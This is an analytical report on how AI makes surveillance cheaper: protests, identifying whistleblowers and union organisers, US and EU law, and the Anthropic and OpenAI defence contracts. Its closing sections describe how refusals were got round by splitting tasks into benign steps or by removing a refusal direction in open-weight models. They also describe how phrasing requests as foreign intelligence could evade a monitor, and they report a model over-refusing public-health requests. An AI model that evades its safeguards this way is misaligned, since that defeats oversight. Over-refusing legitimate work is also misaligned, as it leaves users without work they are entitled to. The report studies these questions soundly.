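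Researchers would also need a count of protests that does not depend on censored news, such as one from independent local observers. Confidential surveys before and after the rollout could show whether people had become less willing to protest. To separate the effect of identification from that of punishment, researchers would need police records of every search, including whom the software identified, whether the match was correct and what the police did next. They would also have to compare places where laws and sentences did not change at the same time as the rollout.

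This would work for local protests, which are common, but not for national uprisings. Suppose an authoritarian country without face recognition has a 1 in 50 chance of a mass uprising each year, and that face recognition halves this to 1 in 100. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group of countries would need roughly

n = 7.84 × (0.02 + 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,350 country-years

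where 7.84 is a constant that follows from those two standards. With 45 countries in each group, researchers would have to wait about 52 years, and surveillance technology would change many times before then.

Historians could find an answer sooner in police archives if a government with such a system fell. They used the Stasi's files to count its informers and learn how it found people. From a modern system's search logs, they could learn which organisers the police discovered only through software, and what those people were planning when the police stopped them.

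## Does it reach whistleblowers and labour organisers?

Whistleblowers and labour organisers usually work for the organisation that wants to stop them. Their employer owns the laptops, email accounts and door locks they use. It bought these for ordinary business, so it has already paid for most of the data collection. It also has a photograph of nearly every employee and often years of their writing. A company or government agency can therefore watch its own staff without collecting data on a whole population, which would be expensive.

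The remaining cost is mostly analysis. In the earlier illustration, an LLM could read a year of one person's messages for about $2. An employer with 2,000 staff would pay about $4,000, plus the cost of software and of people to follow up the results. By comparison, UnityPoint, a hospital company in Iowa, spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on anti-union consultants, according to *Who's Got the Power* (2026). Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, who wrote it, work for two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights.

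American privacy law leaves employers free to use most of the data they hold. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting other people's calls and messages, but Frerick and colleagues describe exceptions that cover much of working life. Employees can consent to monitoring, and courts sometimes infer consent when someone who knows about the monitoring uses a work device for private purposes. The act does not cover silent video. A company that runs its own email system can usually read the messages stored on it. Employees have much better protection for personal accounts with their own passwords.

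### One leaker among fifty people

An employer investigating a leak can often start with a short list of suspects. Suppose only 50 people had access to a leaked document, and the employer has a test that correctly classifies 99 percent of leakers and 99 percent of non-leakers. The table compares this search with others.

| Whom the employer is looking for | Accuracy of the test | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
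|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 leaker among 1,000,000 people | 99% | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 leaker among 50 people | 99% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 67% |
| 1 leaker among 50 people | 90% | 0.90 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 100 union supporters among 200 workers | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The first two rows use the same test and differ only in the base rate. The access log therefore helps the employer more than the test does, because it narrows the search from a million people to 50. Keeping such a log requires no machine learning.

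Even the poor test in the third row would leave only about six suspects, few enough for the employer to interview in a day. But a precision of 67 percent would be a bad basis for dismissing anyone, since one flag in three would be wrong. The calculation also holds only if the leaker is among the 50. If a hacker took the document, or someone borrowed a colleague's password, everyone flagged would be innocent.

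### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Security staff call employees who might misuse their access "insider threats." Software that looks for them records which files people open, what they print or copy, and when they log in. It learns what is usual for each person and for others in the same job, then gives a risk score to any departure from this pattern. An accountant who downloads hundreds of engineering files at midnight would get a high score.

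The software measures how unusual an employee's behaviour is, but the reason may not appear in the data. A whistleblower collecting evidence of fraud, a thief copying trade secrets and an employee who has just joined a new project may all open files they never needed before. A whistleblower who reveals only documents she uses in her normal work may not stand out.

Nobody knows how accurately these systems find whistleblowers. Real cases are rare, employers seldom publish them, and researchers mostly test their methods on simulated records with planted culprits. Employers also cannot count the leakers their software missed.

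US agencies that handle classified information have had to run insider-threat programmes since 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. Two cases from other investigations show what investigators can learn from ordinary records without modern AI.

In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret National Security Agency report on Russian hacking. The agency's records listed six people who had printed it. Investigators checked their computers and found that one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

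The second case involved lawful complaints as well as suspected leaks. From 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration monitored the computers of five scientists who had objected to how it approved medical devices. The software recorded their screens and keystrokes, and captured messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it was investigating the release of companies' confidential information.

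That operation produced about 80,000 pages, which someone had to read. At 300 words a page, they come to about 32 million tokens, which an LLM priced at $2 per million tokens could process for $64. In 2010 the agency had to decide that monitoring five scientists was worth the effort, but at that price it could monitor everyone who had ever filed a complaint.

### Comparing writing styles

Access logs do not help an employer identify a whistleblower who posts a complaint online instead of copying a file. The employer may then try authorship attribution, which compares an anonymous text with writing by known people. People differ in sentence length, punctuation and their use of common words, and they keep many of these habits when they write about different subjects. The best-known success is the identification of J.K. Rowling as the author of a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith.

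One modern method converts a text into a list of numbers that describe its style. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called LISA, which rates each text on 768 features, such as simple language or a negative tone. The system picks the candidate author whose ratings are most similar to those of the anonymous text. An LLM can instead read the anonymous text alongside samples from each candidate and choose between the candidates.

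Accuracy depends above all on whether the system has samples of the candidates' writing. Habib and colleagues first gave three LLMs only a blog post and a list of author labels, and the best did little better than chance. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review from December 2025, describes far better results from systems that had one sample for each author.

| Test | Candidate authors | Random guessing | Accuracy |
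|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, no samples | 3 | 33% | 43% |
| Blog posts, no samples | 15 | 7% | 8% |
| Film reviews and blog posts, one sample each | 10 | 10% | about 85% |
| Computer code, one sample each | hundreds | under 1% | about two-thirds |

The first two rows come from Habib and colleagues, and the others from studies that *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews. Results also varied by model in earlier work that Habib and colleagues cite, where GPT-4 scored about 84 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall and a smaller open model scored about 11 percent. Habib and colleagues found that samples and other information about an author's style improved results, but concluded that current open models still cannot attribute authorship reliably.

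Employers nearly always have samples of their staff's writing from everyday emails and reports. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) tests whether a strict house style hides the individual author, using institutional reports that, unusually, record which staff member drafted each one. The drafters' personal styles remained detectable, even across different document formats.

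With 85 percent accuracy among ten people, an employer would still identify the wrong colleague in about one case in seven. The figure also applies only if one of the ten wrote the text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which an LLM agent looks for several targeted authors in a set of news articles, half of them written by other people. An employer faces the same problem when it does not know whether the anonymous critic is an employee.

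An employer can't identify a whistleblower from the style of a leaked memo that someone else wrote. It can only compare employees' writing with a covering note or an anonymous post, which may be too short. The facts in such a post may reveal more than its style, as Lermen and colleagues found with forum users. These tests show that attribution could help an employer with a short list of suspects, but there is little public evidence that employers use it against whistleblowers.

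### AI and US federal workers in 2025

The most prominent report of AI monitoring inside a government is about opinions rather than leaks. According to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* (April 2025), Trump appointees told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams. A third source said managers had heard that the team was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

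Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using AI this way. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions. After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to make the agency more efficient, but was not using it to make personnel decisions together with DOGE. It did not directly address whether it was using AI to monitor workers.

The watchdog group American Oversight (2025) requested records about the monitoring from several agencies that month. In May, EPIC (2025) began an investigation that also covered similar reports about the Department of Veterans Affairs. Several sources described officials warning staff about AI monitoring, so the evidence for the warnings is reasonably good, but the monitoring itself remains an allegation.

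If a system existed to find criticism in EPA employees' messages, its task would be easier than finding a leaker. The EPA had put nearly 600 employees on leave and said it would cut its budget by 65 percent, so critical messages were probably common, and an LLM could find many of them with few mistakes. It would be much worse at predicting which critics would disobey an instruction or talk to a reporter.

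One manager reportedly told staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did. That warning could silence people even if the software did not exist.

### Whether sources now come forward less

US law protects many whistleblowers from retaliation. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to the public. It does not protect someone who gives classified documents to a newspaper. Other laws cover employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud.

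These laws mostly restrict what an employer may do to a whistleblower, but leave the employer fairly free to search its own systems to identify one. A manager who knows who complained can still find another reason to dismiss that person. After the Food and Drug Administration's surveillance of its scientists became public in 2012, the office that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers urged agencies to ensure that their monitoring did not interfere with lawful disclosures.

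Evidence on whether surveillance has reduced whistleblowing is thin and mixed. In 2014 human rights researchers interviewed dozens of American journalists about the effects of government surveillance and leak prosecutions, and many said that officials had become more reluctant to speak, even about matters that were not secret. Journalists are well placed to notice such a change, but they also have an interest in stronger protection for their sources, and the interviews predate LLMs.

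Tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission rose from about 3,000 in its 2012 financial year to more than 12,000 in 2022, although workplace monitoring spread during that decade. The commission pays large rewards for information that leads to successful cases, and a tip to a regulator is lawful and often confidential. The increase therefore shows that rewards and legal protection can outweigh fear of discovery, but it is weak evidence about people who might have gone to a newspaper.

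Neither kind of evidence isolates the effect of AI. To do that, a study would have to compare similar workplaces before and after some of them introduced AI.

### How employers monitor union drives

Labour organisers cannot hide as well as a lone whistleblower, because they have to talk to their colleagues. Nearly half of American workers say they would vote for a union, close to the share in the last row of the first table, so even a mediocre test can identify union supporters fairly well. The few people who lead a campaign are harder to pick out.

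A company may be able to predict where workers will organise without identifying individuals. In 2020, leaked documents showed that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain that Amazon owns, ranked its stores on a "heat map" by their risk of unionising. The map used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to human resources, safety violations and distance to a union office. Workers cannot avoid such a system by keeping quiet online, because it uses their store's records.

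*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses what a company could do with this forecast. The company might replace staff faster in the stores at risk, or fix a grievance until the risk of a union drive had passed. The leak shows that Whole Foods had the map, but not how well the map predicted union drives or whether it prevented any.

One study examined 142 documents, including court filings, news reports and organisers' accounts, for uses of technology that recurred across campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. It found reports that Amazon had monitored internal messages and private Facebook groups, and had advertised for intelligence analysts to follow union activity. During a strike at Boston University, the online teaching system gave the university access to much of the strikers' course material, which made them easier to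 replace.

The study is a useful catalogue of methods but a poor guide to how common they are, because it covers only employers chosen because technology had already played a large part in resisting a union. It also deliberately leaves out employers' statements. Starbucks, for instance, denies closing stores because of unionisation, although the labour board found otherwise. The study's first author helped organise the union at Boston University.

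Frerick and colleagues report, from surveys of union organisers, that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. In elections where the employer campaigned against the union, the 2021 figure was 36 percent. Organisers may miss secret monitoring or suspect monitoring that did not happen, so the true share could be higher or lower.

#### Amazon's campaign in Bessemer

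In many warehouses, software sets the pace of work, measures each worker's output and recommends discipline. Researchers call this algorithmic management. In *Weaponizing the Workplace*, Wiggin (2025) studied how Amazon used such systems against a union drive at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. He interviewed 42 workers and obtained court documents through a freedom of information request.

Wiggin found that Amazon campaigned against the union through the devices that give workers their instructions. The devices displayed anti-union messages and asked questions that workers thought were meant to reveal whether they supported the union. Boguslaw (2025), reporting on the study for *The American Prospect*, describes compulsory meetings at which staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. The scan reminded workers, as they heard arguments against the union, that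 the company had a file on each of them.

Amazon also quickly made conditions more humane so that workers would feel less need for a union, a tactic Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". Software makes this easier because a company that sets the pace of work centrally can relax it for a whole warehouse at once, then tighten it again after the vote.

The workers in Bessemer rejected the union in 2021 and again in 2022, and later won the right to a third vote. Wiggin's interviews are good evidence of what Amazon did and how workers experienced it, but not of how many votes it changed. Close monitoring does not always prevent a union from winning. Workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, in New York, voted for a union in April 2022, although they still had no contract years later.

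#### Why employers say they monitor

Employers give many reasons for workplace surveillance that have nothing to do with unions. Frerick and colleagues list safety, security, preventing theft, customer satisfaction, accurate performance records and retaining staff. Many of these reasons are genuine. A camera over a loading bay can show how an accident happened, and a hospital has to know who opened a patient's file.

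A camera that an employer installs for another purpose can also record who stopped to talk to a union organiser. The employer's reason for installing a system therefore does not determine how managers later use it. To judge how they used it, someone would need to see which searches they ran and when.

#### What vendors claim

Employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms to avoid unions, by one estimate that Frerick and colleagues cite. Some of this money pays for files on individuals. IRI Consultants, for example, collected details of hospital workers' personalities, finances, families and health, and scored how likely they were to support a union.

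Software companies now offer to do similar work more cheaply. Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys, combines them with information such as sales, productivity and ethnicity to predict which locations, teams and people are more likely to organise. HireRight, a background-checking company, reportedly developed a product to predict from social media whether a job applicant would become a whistleblower.

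Without published error rates, such claims are hard to assess. Predicting who will become a whistleblower is the harder task. Suppose 1 applicant in 200 would ever report wrongdoing, and the software correctly classified 90 percent of these applicants and 90 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag 45 future whistleblowers and 995 other people. An employer might accept this, because the 995 would probably never learn why they were rejected.

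#### What is only feared

LLMs could in principle do much more than these products claim. A manager could ask one to search a year of staff messages and identify who starts discussions about pay and which colleagues respond. The technology exists, but there is no solid public evidence that employers have used an LLM this way.

Employers could also share information about organisers, which could prevent someone who led a campaign at one company from finding work at another. Registries in California and Texas list many data brokers that sell information on union activity, but Frerick and colleagues acknowledge that no definitive evidence connects these brokers with anti-union consultants.

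They also imagine a scheduling system that penalises workers for the conversations and overlapping shifts that organising depends on. A program that rewarded constant activity could do this without anyone intending it, by counting every conversation as wasted time.

Weak disclosure rules are one reason so much remains uncertain. Since 1959, employers and consultants have had to report agreements to persuade workers about unionising, including any surveillance. But consultants who only give employers "advice" and don't speak to workers directly are largely exempt. The Department of Labor estimated in 2016 that ending this exemption would increase consultants' reports from 387 to 4,194 a year. Most of what the public knows about this work therefore comes from leaks and lawsuits, which probably reveal the worst cases rather than the routine ones.

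### What US labour law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to act together over pay and conditions, even without a union. Two warehouse workers who compare their wages are exercising that right. The act does not mention surveillance, but the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces it, has long treated some surveillance as unlawful interference. The act does not protect farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors or supervisors.

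The board's general counsel at the time set out the rules in a memo to her staff (Abruzzo (2022), in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*). An employer breaks the law if it introduces new monitoring in response to organising, uses an existing system to look for organising, or makes workers believe that it is doing either. In past cases, the board ruled against one employer that searched break-room footage for people handing out union leaflets and another that deliberately monitored union supporters' Facebook posts. Workers also have a right to keep their union activity confidential.

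Under these rules, a manager who used an LLM to search the company's messages for union supporters would probably be breaking the law. The rules are much weaker against monitoring that began earlier for another purpose. If a camera that has always covered the car park records a union meeting, the employer usually has not broken the law. This gives companies a reason to install surveillance before anyone starts to organise.

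Proving a violation is difficult. A dismissed worker has to show that she took part in protected activity, that her employer knew, and that hostility to this activity was part of the reason for her dismissal. The employer can then avoid liability by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. Federal law does not require employers to tell workers what they monitor, so she may have no evidence that her employer knew.

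Detailed performance records make such a defence easier. Suppose 40 of 100 warehouse workers missed a target last month, and the company dismissed only the one who was organising. The company could truthfully say that she had missed the target. Like the opposition donors in Barak's tax example, she would need other people's records to show that she had been singled out. If she won, she would usually get her job back and her lost pay, because the act does not provide for fines.

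#### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel, planned to go further by asking the board to presume monitoring unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to prevent a reasonable employee from organising. The employer would then have to show a legitimate need that it could not meet in a less intrusive way. This would have shifted much of the burden of proof from workers, who rarely know how a system works, to the company that runs it.

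Her memo did not change the law. JD Supra's *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rolls Back Biden-Era Guidance Memos* explains that such memos are not binding but indicate what the agency's lawyers intend to pursue. In February 2025, her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it along with many others in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*. He wrote that the backlog of cases had become unsustainable and did not criticise the memo's reasoning.

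The withdrawal left the older rulings in force, so it is still unlawful for employers to search break-room footage for union leaflets. But workers no longer have a general counsel who intends to challenge constant monitoring itself. They cannot easily bring that challenge under the act themselves, because the general counsel decides which complaints go before the board.

#### California's laws of September 2026

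California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. The most relevant to organisers is the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027. Under the act, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result with other information. The employer must also notify the employee, who can ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

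The act also prohibits employers from using such a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). This seems to cover software that identifies likely union supporters for dismissal. It less clearly covers a tool like the Whole Foods map, which ranks stores and need not lead to action against any particular employee.

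A second law, AB 1883, takes effect in January 2027 and bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. The scope of its safety exception is still uncertain. The ban could stop an employer from scoring how angry each worker sounds in staff messages, but it would not prevent a search for the word "union", which doesn't involve inferring emotions.

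Two National Law Review articles from 2026 disagree about who can enforce AB 1883. *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* reports that employees can sue under it. *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* finds no such right, but notes that workers may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under another statute. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. The total could be large if a court counted every monitored employee separately, but a single penalty would be less than a fortieth of what UnityPoint spent on consultants in a day.

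## Can law, contracts and encryption make surveillance costly again?

The high cost of surveillance once protected people from being watched. A limit on surveillance can replace some of that protection if it makes each additional person expensive to watch and the watcher cannot easily remove the limit. In the earlier illustration, a government watched 10 million people for $22.20 each a year. The table starts from that figure and adds one limit at a time.

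| Limit | Added cost per person | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A court order for each person, with five hours of legal work at $50 an hour | $250 | $272.20 |
| One court order for all 10 million people, with $1 million of legal work | $0.10 | $22.30 |
| A supplier's refusal, which makes the government spend $50 million on a replacement | $5 | $27.20 |
| Encryption that makes the government hack each phone | $65,000 | $65,022.20 |

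The first three costs are invented. The fourth comes from a 2016 New York Times report that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, charged governments $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a set-up fee.

Requiring a separate court order for each person adds a cost for every new target, as the Stasi's wages did. A single order for everyone, or a supplier's refusal, adds only to the fixed cost, which is spread over 10 million people. An individual order would also add little to the cost of an ordinary criminal case, since covertly following one suspect on foot costs about $6,000 a day.

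### Face recognition under European law

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned most police use of real-time face recognition in public places. Police may still use it to find missing people, suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. A member state must first pass its own law allowing these exceptions. Each use then needs approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency police can start at once and apply within 24 hours.

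Requiring approval adds the same cost to an operation however many faces the cameras scan. Once a court lets police look for a murder suspect at a railway station, the cameras can scan everyone who walks through. Protesters' main protection is therefore the list of permitted purposes, which does not include monitoring peaceful protest.

Police can avoid much of the ban by searching recorded footage instead of live video. The act classes these searches as high-risk but doesn't forbid them, and once its rules for high-risk systems apply, police will generally have up to 48 hours to get approval. Someone deciding whether to join a march has almost as much to fear from being identified the next day as from being identified on the spot. The act also exempts national security, which governments often cite when they watch dissidents.

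In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to fine people who attended. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of real-time face recognition in public, and attending a banned march is too minor an offence to qualify for its exceptions. But the government could argue that comparing pictures afterwards was not real-time identification. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers at least as much as the AI Act did.

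The European Convention on Human Rights also binds some countries outside the EU. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which arose from the arrest in the Moscow metro, the European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition against a peaceful protester violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. But Russia had left the convention in 2022 and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments, so the ruling cost the Moscow police nothing. Protesters in the 46 countries that still accept the court's authority can cite the ruling as a precedent.

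### Warrants after *Chatrie*

The US Supreme Court extended the protection that *Carpenter* had given to phone location records in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had identified a bank robber, Okello Chatrie, through a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Court ruled six to three that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they have switched on Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that they do not give it up "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

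ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that the police had asked for only two hours of data, so they can no longer assume that a short search needs no warrant. The Court's ruling also weakens the third-party doctrine, an older rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company.

The Court did not decide what a valid geofence warrant must contain. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court left lower courts to decide whether this warrant showed probable cause and was specific enough. Their answer will determine how much harder the ruling makes surveillance. If one warrant can cover everyone near a crime scene, police could identify 500 people at a demonstration with a single application, provided they could cite a crime there. If police need a reason to suspect each person, they could seldom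 use geofences, because they usually turn to them when they have no suspect.

### Data the government can buy

American agencies can also get location data without a warrant by buying it from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information from apps and other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases. It reasoned that a broker sells the data voluntarily, whereas the phone company in *Carpenter* had to obey an order. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this.

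A warrant requirement does little to protect people if the same information is for sale. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought personal information about American military personnel for as little as 12 cents a record. At that price, the $250 spent on legal work for one court order would buy about 2,000 records.

Congress could close this gap but has not. The House passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes a newer bill that would require probable cause before federal law enforcement accessed Americans' private digital data. That bill had been in committee since April 2026.

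### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. A special court instead approves the programme's general rules once a year, so most of the work of getting legal approval is the same however many people the agencies target. If an American writes to one of the targets, the agencies may collect that message too and search for it later.

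Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continued under existing court orders, which allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected, but he still wanted a prompt renewal because internet companies might otherwise refuse to comply. The House had voted in April to extend the law to 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

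More than two dozen civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to ban the purchase of their data from brokers. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups say officials have misused Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also argue that AI makes reform more urgent because it has made the data much cheaper to analyse.

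The Federal Bureau of Investigation replies that more than 99 percent of its searches now comply with the rules. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, disputes the value of that figure, citing media reports that the special court had criticised agencies for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. A compliance rate can cover only recorded searches. LLMs could make this worse, since an agency could have one summarise every message it holds and never search for an American by name. A warrant rule would have to cover that kind of analysis too.

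### When someone else pays for the cameras

City councils can limit local police surveillance by refusing to pay for equipment. EFF, an American digital rights group, describes how police get around this when vendors, donors or federal grants cover the cost. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police decided not to pay $90,000 a year for a system that listens for gunshots, but kept using it when the company offered it free. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant paid for the first year of licence-plate cameras, which then cost the city about $39,000 a year.

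Cameras that are already running may also stay on after a council rejects them. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 contract extension for licence-plate cameras, but the mayor's office let them keep running while a task force reviewed them. EFF campaigns against these systems and picks examples that support its case, so its examples do not show how often councils lose such disputes.

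### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI can restrict its use by contract. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

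In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

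Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government argued that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool, and that the military cannot depend on software whose maker might restrict its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected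 a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use. The judge also said the department was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not require it to accept Anthropic's terms.

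In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two to one. It ruled under a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

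The ruling bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but does not exclude it from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the two courts disagree (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

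Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from obtaining similar AI elsewhere. Anthropic lost a major customer by refusing, and it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other suppliers now have reason to avoid such restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made this argument in a court filing, writing that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a designation.

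### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which let the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

Critics noticed that data from brokers might not count as private. On 2 March OpenAI published an additional clause that bars the department from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, even with bought data. This restricts the department more than American law clearly does.

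The clause applies only to "intentional" surveillance, though, so it may not cover data about Americans that agencies collect while watching foreigners. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) also objected that the government can change what is lawful. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published clauses only partly support this, because they give a date for the policy on autonomous weapons but do not specify which version of the surveillance laws applies.

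The agreement also leaves out the agencies that do much of the government's surveillance. The National Security Agency would need a new contract, and Barak, who works at OpenAI, points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the deal does not involve domestic agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

OpenAI says it can check for violations because the models run only in the cloud, with its own monitoring software and with security-cleared staff involved. This is a real advantage over a contract whose supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model. Barak argues that safeguards do not have to be perfect to prevent *mass* surveillance. Suppose the software catches only 1 improper request in 1,000. An official who looked up one person would almost certainly escape notice, but the chance that 10,000 such requests would all escape is

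0.999^10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

This assumes that the software has the same small chance of catching each request. If an agency phrased its requests to look like foreign intelligence work, the software might miss them all.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if it did find a violation, but doing so would be riskier after the September ruling. OpenAI trains new versions of its models and updates its safeguards, so the government could argue that OpenAI, too, is able to "manipulate" its product.

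### Refusals by models, and models that anyone can run

Developers can also train a model to refuse surveillance work. This would help most when the developer cannot see the customer, but there is little public evidence on how often models refuse. Refusals did not stop Lermen and colleagues from identifying forum users with commercial models, at least with their unpublished prompts. Each step in their system, such as summarising a profile or comparing two profiles, looks like ordinary office work.

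Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A supplier can lift refusals for a police force in the same way.

Developers sometimes ban users whom they catch using their models for surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. That October, the company reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including one whose user had asked for help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. These reports show that people have tried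 to use commercial models for political surveillance, but they cover only the users OpenAI detected.

The social media tool itself appeared to run on Llama, an open-weight model published by Meta. Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot monitor these users or cut them off. Training such a model to refuse requests is also of limited use. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that they could largely disable refusals in 13 open-weight models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal calculations.

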